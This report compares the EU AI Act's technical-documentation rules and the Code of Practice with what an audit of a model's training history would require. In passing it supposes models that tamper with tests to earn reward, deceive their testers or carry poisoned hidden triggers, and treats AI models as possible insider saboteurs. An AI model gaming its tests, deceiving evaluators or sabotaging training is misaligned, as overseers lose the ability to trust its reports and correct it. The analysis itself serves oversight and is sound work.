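# EU AI Act Annex XI technical documentation compared with what a training-trajectory audit needs

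## What a training run leaves behind, and two reasons to keep a record of it

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires companies that place broadly capable AI models on the EU market to keep technical documentation of them, including how the models were trained. Annex XI of the Act lists the minimum contents. People who study how models acquire their behaviour also want a record of training, but they want it to examine how a model changed along the way. This report calls such an examination a "trajectory audit", a term that is not among the 68 definitions in *Article 3* of the Act, as the European Commission publishes it.

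Whether one file could serve both purposes depends on what a training run produces, and on how much of it anybody keeps.

### From random numbers to a finished model

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and an architecture, which is a fixed recipe for computing an output from an input and the weights. The initial weights are random numbers from a pseudo-random generator. The generator produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed, so anyone with the seed and the code can reproduce the initial weights. A configuration file sets most other things in advance, such as the size of the model, the number of examples per training step and how much the weights can change at each step.

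Pretraining comes next. Engineers collect text, often trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words), and software shuffles it and cuts it into batches. For each batch, the model predicts every next token, and the software measures how wrong the predictions were (the loss). The software then computes the gradient, which indicates the direction to change each weight to reduce the loss, and a routine called the optimiser moves all the weights a little in that direction. This process repeats with each new batch, perhaps several hundred thousand times. The sequence in which examples arrive across the batches is called the data order. Most optimisers also keep their own numbers between steps, typically running averages of recent gradients.

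Machines often fail during the weeks a training run takes, so the software regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's weights at that moment. A checkpoint is enough to run the model as it then was. To resume training exactly, engineers need the full training state, which also includes the optimiser's averages, the state of the random-number generator and the position in the data. The software also logs the loss, the size of the gradients and any hardware faults. Staff watch these logs, and if the loss suddenly jumps, they may return to an earlier checkpoint, skip the batches that caused the jump and restart. They may also branch, which means training two continuations from one checkpoint on different data and keeping the better one. The finished model is then the end of one path through a tree of checkpoints, and the reasons for choosing that path are recorded in chat messages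 and notebooks, if at all.

Post-training covers the later stages of training that shape the model's behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks in environments. Each environment combines a task with a way to score the result, such as a programming problem with a set of tests. The record of one attempt is called a rollout. The optimiser then makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Rollouts change what "training data" means, because they do not exist before the run. The model produces them during training, and they depend on its weights at that moment. Someone who wants to know which behaviour earned reward at step 500 needs the environment, the scoring code and the rollouts from that step. The training procedure does not require a company to keep those rollouts after the update.

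Legally, all of this is the life of a single model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) start the lifecycle at the large pre-training run, which builds the model's general capabilities, and include whatever the same company does to the model afterwards. The company must draw up documentation for each model it places on the market and keep it up to date. A checkpoint from halfway through training is a stage of that model, so it has no documentation of its own.

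### The same examples in a different order

Data order can look like a clerical detail. A toy case with two steps of gradient descent is enough to show otherwise. Suppose a model has one weight, *w*, and gives *w* as its answer to everything. Example A has the right answer 10 and example B the right answer 2. Let the loss on an example with right answer *y* be ½(*w* − *y*)², which makes the gradient *w* − *y*. With a step size of 0.5, each update replaces *w* by

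*w* − 0.5 × (*w* − *y*),

which moves the weight halfway towards the right answer. Training starts from *w* = 0.

| Order | Weight after step 1 | Weight after step 2 | Loss before each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 5 | 3.5 | 50, then 4.5 |
| B, then A | 1 | 5.5 | 2, then 40.5 |

The two runs use the same examples, code, starting weight and number of steps, but they end at different weights. The second gradient depends on the weight after the first step, so the later example affects the result more. For a step size *η*, the gap between the two final weights is *η*² × (10 − 2), which is 2 here. With a step size of 0.01 it would be only 0.0008, and swapping two examples in a real run usually has a similarly small effect. But a real run has very many steps and billions of interacting weights, so small differences can grow. Training on two shuffles of the same corpus commonly produces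 models with similar overall loss but different weights.

The grouping also matters. If A and B share a batch, the software averages their gradients and *w* goes from 0 to 3 in one step. Their order within the batch makes no difference apart from rounding.

The example also shows why a checkpoint doesn't contain the full training state. Suppose the optimiser uses momentum, adding half of its previous step direction to each new gradient. Step 1 on example A still takes *w* from 0 to 5, and the optimiser stores the value −10. On example B the gradient is 3, adding half of −10 gives −2, and *w* moves to 6. Someone who saved the checkpoint *w* = 5 but not the stored −10 would resume on example B and get 3.5 instead of 6.

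### Whom the Act binds, and since when

The Act's duties fall on the provider of a general-purpose AI model. Article 3 defines this as a model that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be integrated into many downstream systems. The definition excludes models still in research or prototyping that have not reached the market. The provider is the company or other body that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, for a fee or for free. It can be based outside the EU. Under the European Commission's interpretation, someone who fine-tunes another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and then has to document only the modification. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises providers, and the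 Act's references to it mean the Commission.

"Significant generality" is hard to measure, so the Commission uses training compute as a stand-in, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as a single multiplication. Its indicative criterion for a general-purpose model is training compute above 10^23 FLOP together with the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. A model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, while a model below the threshold still counts if it shows significant generality.

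The second figure is a hundred times higher and is set in the Act itself. Under *Article 51* in the European Commission's edition, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A model with such capabilities is a model with systemic risk, and its provider has further duties. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. A provider is supposed to estimate the total compute before the large pre-training run begins and, if the estimate is below the threshold, to keep monitoring the total during the run.

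For large language models of the common dense type, in which every weight takes part in processing every token, the guidelines offer a rule of thumb:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *C* is the compute in FLOP, *P* the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. The factor 6 comes from roughly two operations per weight and token to make the prediction and four to work out the gradient. One of the Commission's own examples has 1.54 billion weights and 18 trillion tokens, which gives about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, just over the lower line. A model with 100 billion weights and 17 trillion tokens would just cross the upper one. Providers may instead multiply the number of chips by the time in use, the peak speed and the average utilisation. Either way the estimate may be off by 30 per cent.

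As a general rule, compute counts toward the upper threshold if it contributed to the model's capabilities. If a provider generates 100 synthetic samples that are not publicly accessible and trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. Compute used for evaluations does not count, nor does compute used for experiments that informed the staff but contributed nothing to the model. By the same reasoning, compute used on an abandoned branch would presumably not count.

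A FLOP total is useful for deciding who has which duties, but it is very weak evidence about the course of training, since both orders in the toy example use the same number of operations.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though models on the market before that day have until 2 August 2027 to comply. During the first year the Commission could not enforce the duties, and the AI Office held what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with providers of the most advanced models. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An amending package postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, but the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* keeps August 2025 as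 the starting date for general-purpose models. The AI Office made its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

The Code of Practice is a voluntary code that helps providers comply with the Act. Independent experts prepared it, and it was published on 10 July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed it as an adequate means of demonstrating compliance. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's edition, allows providers to rely on such a code until a harmonised European standard exists. Providers that don't sign have the same legal duties and must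 show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. The signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins' overview, *EU AI Act* (2025), signatories can still be fined, but the AI Office will take their commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount.

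### What a record allows its reader to do

Under Article 53, the provider draws up the documentation so that it can give it to the AI Office and national authorities on request. An official can use it to check whether the required items are present and consistent with one another, and whether the model has crossed a threshold. A careful written account is often enough for this, because the official is checking whether the provider has met a duty to inform.

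A training-trajectory auditor checks a provider's claims about how it trained a model. For example, the provider may claim that it used only certain data, or that an unwanted behavior first appeared in post-training. To test such a claim, the auditor needs evidence that could show it to be false. The provider's written account cannot serve as that evidence, because it is where the provider makes the claim.

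A description, a log and an artefact that someone else can re-run are different kinds of record. For the toy model, "One weight, two examples, two steps, step size 0.5" is a description. It is accurate, but it fits both runs. A fuller description could state the order of the examples, but the reader would still have to trust that it was correct.

A log is a record that the software writes during the run. If the losses in it are 50 and then 4.5, example A came first; if they are 2 and then 40.5, example B did. A reader can therefore use a log to answer questions that a description leaves open, provided that nobody has altered it. It is also limited to what somebody decided to measure at the time. If nobody tested the model for deception at step 40,000, the loss curve can't show whether it was deceptive then.

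Anyone with the starting weight, the two examples in order and the update rule can repeat the calculation. If the provider says that B came first and that the final weight was 3.5, the calculation gives 5.5, so the claim is false. At full scale, the equivalent is a training transcript: the data in order, the code, the settings, the seeds and the checkpoints. An auditor has to allow for a rerun that matches only approximately, because chips can round differently. With only a single checkpoint, an auditor can put new questions to the model as it stood at that moment, including questions nobody thought of during the run, but can't see how the weights got there. With a full training state, the code and the next stretch of data, the auditor can repeat that stretch.

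These materials also differ in how much storage they need and whether they can be produced after the run. A checkpoint of a model with 100 billion weights takes 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and in a common set-up the full training state takes about seven times as much. A description takes a few pages, and the provider can write it months after the run. An intermediate checkpoint is available later only if someone saved it at the time or kept everything needed to compute it again.

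## What Annex XI and the Model Documentation Form require of every provider

Whether the AI Act obliges companies to keep intermediate checkpoints depends mainly on Article 53(1)(a). In Better Regulation's reproduction of the text, every provider of a general-purpose AI model must draw up and keep up to date technical documentation of the model, "including its training and testing process and the results of ...". The documentation must contain, "at a minimum", the information in Annex XI. The provider prepares it to give, on request, to the AI Office and the national competent authorities, which supervise the Act in the member states.

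Section 1 of Annex XI applies to every provider, and Section 2 adds items for models with systemic risk. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)* has the Official Journal wording. Prighter's *Annex XI Technical documentation referred to in Article 53(1), point (a)* has the same list but omits a sentence on energy.

Point 1 of Section 1 calls for a general description of the model. It covers the intended tasks and the kinds of AI system that can incorporate the model, the acceptable use policies, the release date and methods of distribution, the architecture and number of parameters (weights), the type and format of inputs and outputs, and the licence. Point 2 calls for more detail on all of this, and for relevant information about the development process:

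- (a) the technical means, such as instructions and tools, that others need to integrate the model into AI systems;
- (b) the design specifications of the model and of the training process, including training methods, the key design choices with their rationale and assumptions, what the model is designed to optimise for and the relevance of the different parameters;
- (c) information on the training, testing and validation data, including type, provenance, curation, number of data points, scope and main characteristics, how the provider obtained and selected the data, and its measures to detect unsuitable sources and identifiable biases;
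- (d) the computational resources used for training, the training time, and "other relevant details related to the training";
- (e) the known or estimated energy consumption, which the provider may derive from its computational resources if it doesn't know the figure.

The weights themselves appear in this list only as a number to report.

### How far the wording reaches

The words "at least" introduce the whole list, so it is a minimum. A recital in the Act's explanatory preamble likewise calls it a "minimal set of elements". Article 53(1)(a) also mentions the results of the model's evaluation, which Annex XI lists only in Section 2. On a literal reading, the provider of an ordinary model who documented only the items in Section 1 would therefore still owe the AI Office the evaluation results.

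The annex's opening sentence adds "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". This lets the provider of a small, low-risk model write less, and one could also read it as requiring more from the provider of a large one. The annex doesn't specify how much detail a model of a given size requires, for example about the optimiser.

The phrase "other relevant details" in point 2(d) of Annex XI does not seem to require providers to keep checkpoints, though anyone looking for such a duty will probably start there. The phrase is open-ended and concerns training, and the order of the data is surely a relevant detail, since it affects the final weights. But the phrase comes at the end of a list about computing resources and time, and lawyers usually interpret a general term at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it. More importantly, point 2(d) only requires documentation.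 A provider could properly document its checkpoints by writing "We saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and deleted all but the last", and an auditor would have no earlier checkpoints to examine. The recital also calls the transparency measures "proportionate", which fits badly with an unwritten duty to store hundreds of training states at more than a terabyte each.

The European Commission does not discuss the phrase in its guidelines. The guidelines are not binding on providers anyway, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

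The Commission could settle the matter by adding items to the annex through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. This power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless either institution opposes the extension. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the package that postponed the rules for high-risk systems, keeps the power in place and does not change Article 53 or Annex XI. It lets smaller companies document high-risk AI systems on a simplified form but provides no such form for general-purpose models.

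### One form, three readers

The Code of Practice turns Section 1 of Annex XI into the Model Documentation Form. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani) commits signatories to documenting at least all the information the Form lists by the time they place a model on the market. Signatories may use a different layout, and they keep superseded versions until ten years after the model reached the market. The Form also matters to companies that didn't sign, because the Commission expects them to explain how their own measures meet the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code and explaining the gaps.

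Crosses beside each field mark its intended readers, who may be the AI Office, national authorities or "downstream providers", meaning companies that want to build the model into their own AI systems. Signatories make the fields for downstream providers available to them without waiting for a request. The AI Office receives its fields only on request. It must state the legal basis and purpose, and may ask only for items strictly necessary for its task at the time. National authorities request their fields through the AI Office, typically when checking a high-risk system that one company built on another company's model. Officials may therefore not read a completed Form for years.

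The three groups also get different levels of detail:

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | One of eight ranges | One of eight ranges |
| Number of data points | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
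| Training time | Wall-clock days and hardware days, one significant figure each | One of four ranges | Nothing |
| Energy used for training | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Nothing |
| Description of training, reasons for design choices | Full text | Full text | Nothing |
| How the provider obtained and selected data | Full text | Full text | Nothing |
| Data types, provenance and curation | Full text | Full text | Full text |

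The Form's intended recipients differ from the annex's in one field. Annex XI lists the technical means of integration among the information for the authorities, but the Form marks that field for downstream providers only. The Form also does little to reflect the annex's wording on size and risk profile. The provider of a 1.5-billion-parameter model fills in the same fields, at the same recommended lengths, as the provider of a trillion-parameter model.

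Besides the items in the table, the Form has fields for the provider's legal name, the model's name and versions, release dates and any earlier model that this one modifies. It also has fields for distribution channels, licences, the acceptable use policy, intended uses and the hardware and software needed to run the model. The recommended length is 20 words for the architecture and 100 for the rest of the model's design. Most of this describes the finished model, while the fields on training, data, computation and energy cover how it was made.

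### Six hundred words on the training process

Two fields cover the training process itself. In the first, the provider describes the main stages, the methods, the key design choices and assumptions, what it designed the model to optimise for, and the relevance of the different parameters. The recommended length is 400 words. In the second, the provider explains in about 200 words how and why it made the key design choices.

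Oliver and Bommasani include a sample description of about 80 words. In it, the model starts from random weights and is trained in two steps with the Adam optimiser. It first learns to predict the next word of a large corpus in one full pass over the data ("a single epoch"). Post-training then makes ten passes over "a dataset of human preferences" so that the model reflects human values and gives users more helpful answers.

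This description is even less specific than "one weight, two examples, two steps". The sample doesn't give the step size, batch size, number of steps or seed, so many different runs would fit it, including runs that used the same examples in a different order. The recommended length is five times that of the sample, which leaves room for a conscientious provider to add how the step size changed over time, which data it used at each stage and where staff returned to an earlier checkpoint. But the field probably doesn't require these details. For example, a decision to skip 200 batches after a jump in the loss may have affected the final weights, but few people would call it a key design choice.

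For reinforcement learning, the most useful part of the field is the statement of what the provider designed the model to optimise for. A provider could truthfully answer "correct solutions to programming problems". But someone who suspects the model earned reward by tampering with the tests would need the tests and the model's attempts, and the Form has no place for either.

### Fourteen hundred words on data

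The provider first ticks boxes for the type of data (text, images, audio, video) and for its provenance. The provenance boxes cover web crawling, publicly available datasets, private datasets from third parties, user data, data collected by other means and synthetic data that is not publicly accessible. Five text fields follow:

| Field | Recommended words |
|---|---|
| How the provider obtained and selected the data, including annotation and the generation of synthetic data | 300 |
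| Scope and main characteristics, such as subject, geography and language | 200 |
| Curation, such as cleaning, normalisation and augmentation | 300 |
| Measures to detect unsuitable sources, such as illegal content | 400 |
| Measures to detect identifiable biases | 200 |

The description of the training data totals 1,400 words, more than twice the space for the training process. For a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, that is about one word per ten billion tokens. This is enough to explain a filtering policy. It may also support a copyright holder's complaint if the account of web crawling conflicts with something the provider has claimed elsewhere. A reader can't determine from the description whether a particular document was in the corpus.

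The data fields describe the corpus as a whole and don't record the order in which it is used in training. If a provider moved all its mathematical texts from the middle of the run to the last tenth, the resulting model might be noticeably better at mathematics, but every answer in the data fields could stay the same. The provider might mention the change under the design of the training process if it considered the change a key choice.

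The Form also has no rule for counting data that the model sees more than once. The provider reports the number of data points separately for training, testing and validation and defines the unit, for example tokens. One of the Commission's examples for estimating compute is a model with 2.6 billion parameters that trained on 61 billion tokens for 164 epochs, or about 10 trillion tokens counting repeats. Its provider could justify entering either 6.1 × 10^10 or 1.0 × 10^13. A reader could tell which count the provider used only if the description of the training process gave the number of epochs, as the sample does.

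### Which computation counts

Until the European Commission adopts a delegated act on measurement, the provider chooses its own method of estimating compute and describes it in the Form. Under the Commission's guidelines, training compute for a model without systemic risk includes only the operations that directly contribute to updating the weights. To decide whether a model has systemic risk, however, the provider must use the cumulative figure, which also includes other compute, such as that used to generate private synthetic data. For example, a provider who spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP on updates and 3 × 10^24 on generating its own training examples has a cumulative total of 1.1 × 10^25. This total exceeds the upper threshold of 10^25, although the updates alone do not.

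If a provider merges or averages the weights of several models, the compute used to train each set of weights counts. If it distils a large model by training a smaller one to imitate it, the compute used to train the large model does not count. Training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score outputs during reinforcement learning, does not count either. The provider can also leave out compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data or to repeat calculations to save memory. Operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision.

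Some of these exclusions are sensible for a threshold that serves as a proxy for capability, but they also leave out computation that directly influenced the model's behaviour. For example, the total omits the operations used to train a reward model, even though the reward model may determine which answers the main model learns to give.

If the provider uses its threshold estimate in the Form, with the permitted error of 30 per cent, the true value behind an entry of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP could be anywhere from about 1.7 to 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimate is then not precise enough to justify the second significant figure.

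An official with the AI Office's version can at least check the figures against one another. Hardware days, such as one chip running for one day (86,400 seconds), already combine the number of chips with the time in use, so the Commission's hardware method needs only the peak speed and the average utilisation in addition. The examples in the Form are 4 × 10^5 days on Nvidia A100 chips and 2 × 10^5 days on the faster H100. With the peak speeds and the 50 per cent utilisation that the Commission assumes in its own examples, the calculation is

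4 × 10^5 × 86,400 × 3 × 10^14 × 0.5 ≈ 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP for the A100s,

2 × 10^5 × 86,400 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.5 ≈ 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP for the H100s,

or about 1.4 × 10^25 in total. The Form's example of a compute entry is 2.4 × 10^25. These are unrelated illustrations, but if one provider reported both figures, the chips would have had to run at about 87 per cent of their peak speed. Even with the most generous rounding of the hardware days, the utilisation would have to exceed 70 per cent. An official would have good reason to ask how.

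The sizes of the model and its training data provide another check on the reported compute. With the Form's examples of 7.3 × 10^10 parameters and 1.5 × 10^13 tokens, the rule of six operations per parameter and token gives 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP. A much larger reported total could reflect repeated passes over the data, a large amount of synthetic data, or a mistake. A national authority, which has only ranges and orders of magnitude, could catch only gross discrepancies. Agreement among the numbers would show only that the provider's account is coherent, because someone who invented a run could use the same formulas to make the figures agree.

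The energy fields are less demanding. The provider reports the energy used for training in megawatt-hours, measured or estimated, and describes its method in about 100 words. If a cloud company or chip supplier won't provide the information needed, the provider may enter "N/A" and state what is missing. Energy consumption in use depends on many things besides the model, so the Form instead requires the number of operations for a benchmark task, such as generating 100,000 tokens on stated hardware. A common method for reporting energy may take some time. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that an internal Commission note listed energy reporting among the matters to put aside that year.

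### Records of the model itself

The "model authenticity" field comes closest to a technical record of the weights. In it, the provider gives evidence of the model's provenance and authenticity, where available. If the provider distributes the model as files, this evidence can be a secure hash, a short string computed from a file's contents that changes if even one weight changes. The AI Office could later hash a copy to check whether it is the model the provider released. If customers reach the model only through the provider's servers, a web address is enough. The address identifies the service, but the provider can replace the weights and keep the same address.

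A provider could also hash each checkpoint during the run and record the hashes in the file. They would take up almost no space, reveal almost nothing about the model, and make it very hard to substitute a different checkpoint later. But the field concerns the released model, so the Form does not require providers to hash checkpoints.

The Form also has a field for additional assets, such as training data, data-processing code and training code, which an auditor would need to repeat part of a run. The provider lists only the assets it makes available, with their licences and means of access, so a company that publishes only the finished model has nothing to enter.

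The Form has no field for intermediate checkpoints, optimiser states, random seeds, the order of batches, or records of individual training examples or rollouts. It also has no field for the loss curve or evaluation results, although Article 53(1)(a) itself mentions evaluation results. Providers can keep all of these and hand them over if they wish, but a signatory that has kept none of them can still complete every field truthfully, provided that it recorded the required descriptions and totals.

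### Open models and modified models

Some providers don't have to fill in the Form. Article 53(2) exempts providers of models under a free and open-source licence from the technical documentation and the documentation for downstream providers, as long as the weights and the information on architecture and usage are public. The exemption does not extend to models with systemic risk.

The Commission interprets the conditions strictly. The licence must allow anyone to obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A research-only licence doesn't qualify, and neither does one that requires a further licence above a certain number of monthly users. The provider may require attribution and include proportionate terms against uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. It may not charge for the model, offer it free to academics but charge companies, or host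 it only on a site funded by advertising. It may sell optional support.

The Act's preamble justifies the exemption on the grounds that such models are already highly transparent. Anyone can download and test the finished model, but the conditions for the exemption don't require the provider to disclose how it trained the model. The Commission itself concedes that an open release doesn't necessarily reveal much about the training data, so exempt providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. But they need not describe the stages of training or explain their design choices. An auditor may therefore have more to work with in an open model's weights but less in its documentation.

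More open models may fall outside the exemption. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the 10^25 threshold in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. If the threshold does not change, providers of any open models that pass it will have to produce the full documentation.

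A company that modifies someone else's model has a lighter duty, and usually none. The rule of thumb for dense language models makes the Commission's criterion, a third of the original training compute, easy to picture. The number of weights is the same before and after, so

(6 × *P* × *D*_new) / (6 × *P* × *D*_original) = *D*_new / *D*_original,

and the criterion comes down to whether the new training uses more than a third as many tokens as the original. For a model that trained on 18 trillion tokens, the line is at 6 trillion. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet it, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional.

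If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP for an original model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for one without. This makes the limit oddly low for models just below the upper threshold. A company that knows the original took 9 × 10^24 FLOP can use up to 3 × 10^24 without becoming a provider, but one that doesn't know and can't estimate the figure reaches the limit at about 3.3 × 10^22, roughly a hundredth of that.

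A modifier who crosses the threshold must include any new sources of training data in its documentation of the modification. If the original model has systemic risk, the modified model is also treated as having it, and the modifier must notify the Commission. Below the threshold, the documentation duty depends on who did the training. When the original provider fine-tunes its own model on ten billion tokens, the result is a later stage of the same model, and the provider must update the documentation if anything relevant has changed. If an outside company runs the same fine-tuning on the same examples, Article 53 does not require anyone to record it, even though the effect on the model's behaviour is the same.

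## What providers of models with systemic risk must add

The evaluation results missing from the Model Documentation Form belong to Section 2 of Annex XI. In the copy by Mishcon de Reya, the section has three points:

- Point 1 calls for a detailed description of the provider's evaluation strategies and the results. The strategies must include criteria, metrics and a method for identifying limitations, and the provider may use public test protocols or other methods.
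- Point 2 calls, where applicable, for a detailed description of the measures for adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, and for "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning".
- Point 3 calls, where applicable, for a detailed description of the system architecture, meaning how the software components feed into one another.

Point 2 bears most directly on the course of training, because it is the only part of the annex that names a post-training technique. Its awkward grammar leaves it unclear whether the point covers only the testing of adaptations or also the adaptations themselves. On the wider reading, a provider would have to describe in detail, for instance, how it fine-tuned the model on examples of refusals and then applied reinforcement learning on programming problems.

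Section 2 covers only documentation. Article 55 also requires these providers to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) covers both sets of duties in its Safety and Security Chapter, which has ten commitments. The chapter's chairs assumed that it would cover about 5 to 15 providers, according to a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI.

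### Four descriptions and a record of decisions

Measure 10.1 of the Chapter is the counterpart of Section 2. Signatories draw up four detailed descriptions and give them to the AI Office on request:

| Description under Measure 10.1 | Closest item in Annex XI |
|---|---|
| The model's architecture | Section 1, point 1(d) |
| How AI systems integrate the model, as far as the signatory knows | Section 2, point 3 |
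| The evaluations under the Chapter, with their strategies and results | Section 2, point 1, and the adversarial testing in point 2 |
| The safety mitigations | The adaptations in Section 2, point 2, but only in part |

The last row leaves a gap because Annex XI refers to model adaptations in general, while Measure 10.1 covers only those that serve safety. The Chapter lists fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests as an example of a safety mitigation, so a signatory would describe it in detail. Reinforcement learning on programming problems is usually meant to make the model more capable, so a signatory could leave it out of this file and cover it only in the Form and in a high-level account elsewhere, even though a model might learn to tamper with tests during this training.

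A cautious signatory would describe such training in detail anyway. Samwald and colleagues acknowledge that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The Council of the EU (2026) likewise wrote, in a recital to the package that amended the Act, that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

Measure 10.1 also requires signatories to keep track of the "key decisions" in their assessment and mitigation of systemic risk. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may continue developing a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, so continuing a run after a worrying test result is clearly a key decision. Skipping batches to keep the run stable probably isn't one, but returning to an earlier checkpoint because the model had begun to deceive its testers would be. Whether a decision belongs in the record therefore depends on the reason for it, not on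 its effect on the weights.

Signatories don't have to collect this information in one place. They may compile it when the AI Office asks, perhaps years after the run. An auditor would then want the original messages and notebooks as well as the summary.

### The Model Report

Signatories send the AI Office a Model Report without waiting for a request. Measure 7.1 requires the report to include a "high-level description" of the model and of how the signatory developed it, including the training method and data. The Chapter sets no recommended length. "We pretrained the model on web pages, code and licensed books, fine-tuned it on human demonstrations and then used reinforcement learning" is a high-level description, though it might be a thin one. An official will often learn more about training from the Form.

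Measure 7.1 adds two useful requirements. First, the signatory must explain how the training method and data differ from those of its other models on the market. If a new model received five times as much reinforcement learning as its predecessor, the comparison should include this. Second, the signatory must describe how it has used the model in developing, overseeing or evaluating models. If model A graded model B's answers during B's reinforcement learning, A's report should disclose this, although someone examining B would have to think to look in A's report.

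Other measures add information about changes between releases. Under Measure 7.3, the signatory describes at a high level the techniques and assets it intends to use to develop the model over the next six months. Measure 7.5 covers material changes in the risk landscape, such as a model's chain of thought (the text in which it reasons before answering) becoming harder for people to read. An official could see such a change by comparing successive reports, but couldn't tell when in training it began.

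### Trajectories in tests

Measure 7.3 also requires the Model Report to contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, "such as completions, generations, and/or trajectories". A trajectory in this sense is a record of what the model did in one test. If the task is to repair a program, the trajectory might show that the model read three files, changed one, ran the tests and reported success. The model's weights stay the same throughout the test, whereas a training-trajectory audit examines how they changed during training.

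The rollouts from reinforcement learning look much like these trajectories, but Measure 7.3 covers only samples from evaluations.

Even as evidence about the finished model, five samples are few. If a model tampers with the tests in 1 per cent of its attempts, the chance that five random samples include at least one such attempt is

1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 0.049,

or about 5 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance, an official would need 299 samples. Two other rules help. The signatory must include particular trajectories that materially inform the understanding of a risk, and it must provide a sufficiently large number of random samples if the AI Office asks for more. The first rule works only if somebody at the company noticed the tampering. The second assumes that the signatory still has the records or can repeat the test on the same version of the model.

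### Tests during the run

Of the provisions, Measure 1.2 comes closest to covering the course of training. It commits signatories to "lighter-touch model evaluations", such as automated tests, at appropriate trigger points throughout the lifecycle. Signatories can define these points by time, training compute, development stage or in several other ways, and they describe and justify their choice in a company-wide safety framework. A framework document on the website of METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, includes trigger points throughout development and deployment for both lighter and full evaluations.

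Suppose a signatory plans a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP and tests the model for deception after every 10^25 FLOP. The rates of deceptive answers are 1, 1, 6, 2 and 2 per cent, which suggests that something happened between the second and third tests. To find out whether the rise was real, an auditor would want to retest the third checkpoint with different questions. To look for the cause, the auditor would also need the full training state at the second test and the data the model was trained on between the two tests. Measure 1.2 requires the signatory to run the tests, but the signatory may delete each checkpoint afterwards.

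The scores from lighter evaluations under Measure 1.2 probably belong in the documentation, because Measure 10.1 covers evaluations "conducted pursuant to this Chapter". They are the best evidence about the course of training that the Code requires anyone to record.

Its quality depends on the signatory's choices. A signatory that set its trigger points at the end of pretraining and the end of post-training would have only one measurement for all of pretraining. It would have to justify this in its framework, but the Code sets no minimum number of tests. The lighter evaluations are also exempt from the standards in Appendix 3, including reproducibility (getting consistent results when a test is repeated under the same conditions). For full evaluations, a signatory might meet that standard without keeping the tested weights. Samwald and colleagues suggest showing reproducibility by other means,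 such as giving the AI Office the test data, code and details of the test environment.

### Checks on the training data

Data poisoning means planting examples in training data to give a model a hidden behaviour, such as writing insecure code whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. Measure 3.1 lists reviews of training data for signs of poisoning or tampering among eight ways to gather information about a risk, alongside web searches and expert interviews. The words "such as" introduce the list, so a signatory may choose other methods. The measure classes these reviews as "model-independent information", which the Chapter's glossary defines as information not tied to a specific model, so the measure is an unlikely basis for a duty to preserve the data from a particular run.

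Appendix 4.4 is firmer. Signatories check training data for signs of tampering to reduce the risk of sabotage by insiders, which under the Chapter can include AI models. A signatory may use another method if it achieves the same objective and the signatory justifies it in its Model Report.

In either case the signatory has to carry out a check, and the file will contain at most a description of it. The signatory doesn't have to keep the data or record when each part was used in training. If researchers discover a new form of poisoning a year later, an outsider can look for it only if the signatory happened to keep the data. An outsider who finds it would still need the data order to work out which checkpoints came before the poisoned examples.

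### What evaluators can examine

Signatories must complete a full risk assessment at least before release, and Appendix 3.4 governs the access given to the teams that evaluate the model for it. The teams receive, "as appropriate", relevant training data, past evaluation results, and access to activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing an input), gradients, logits (the raw scores behind its outputs) and chains of thought. The drafters consider at least 20 business days suitable for most evaluations.

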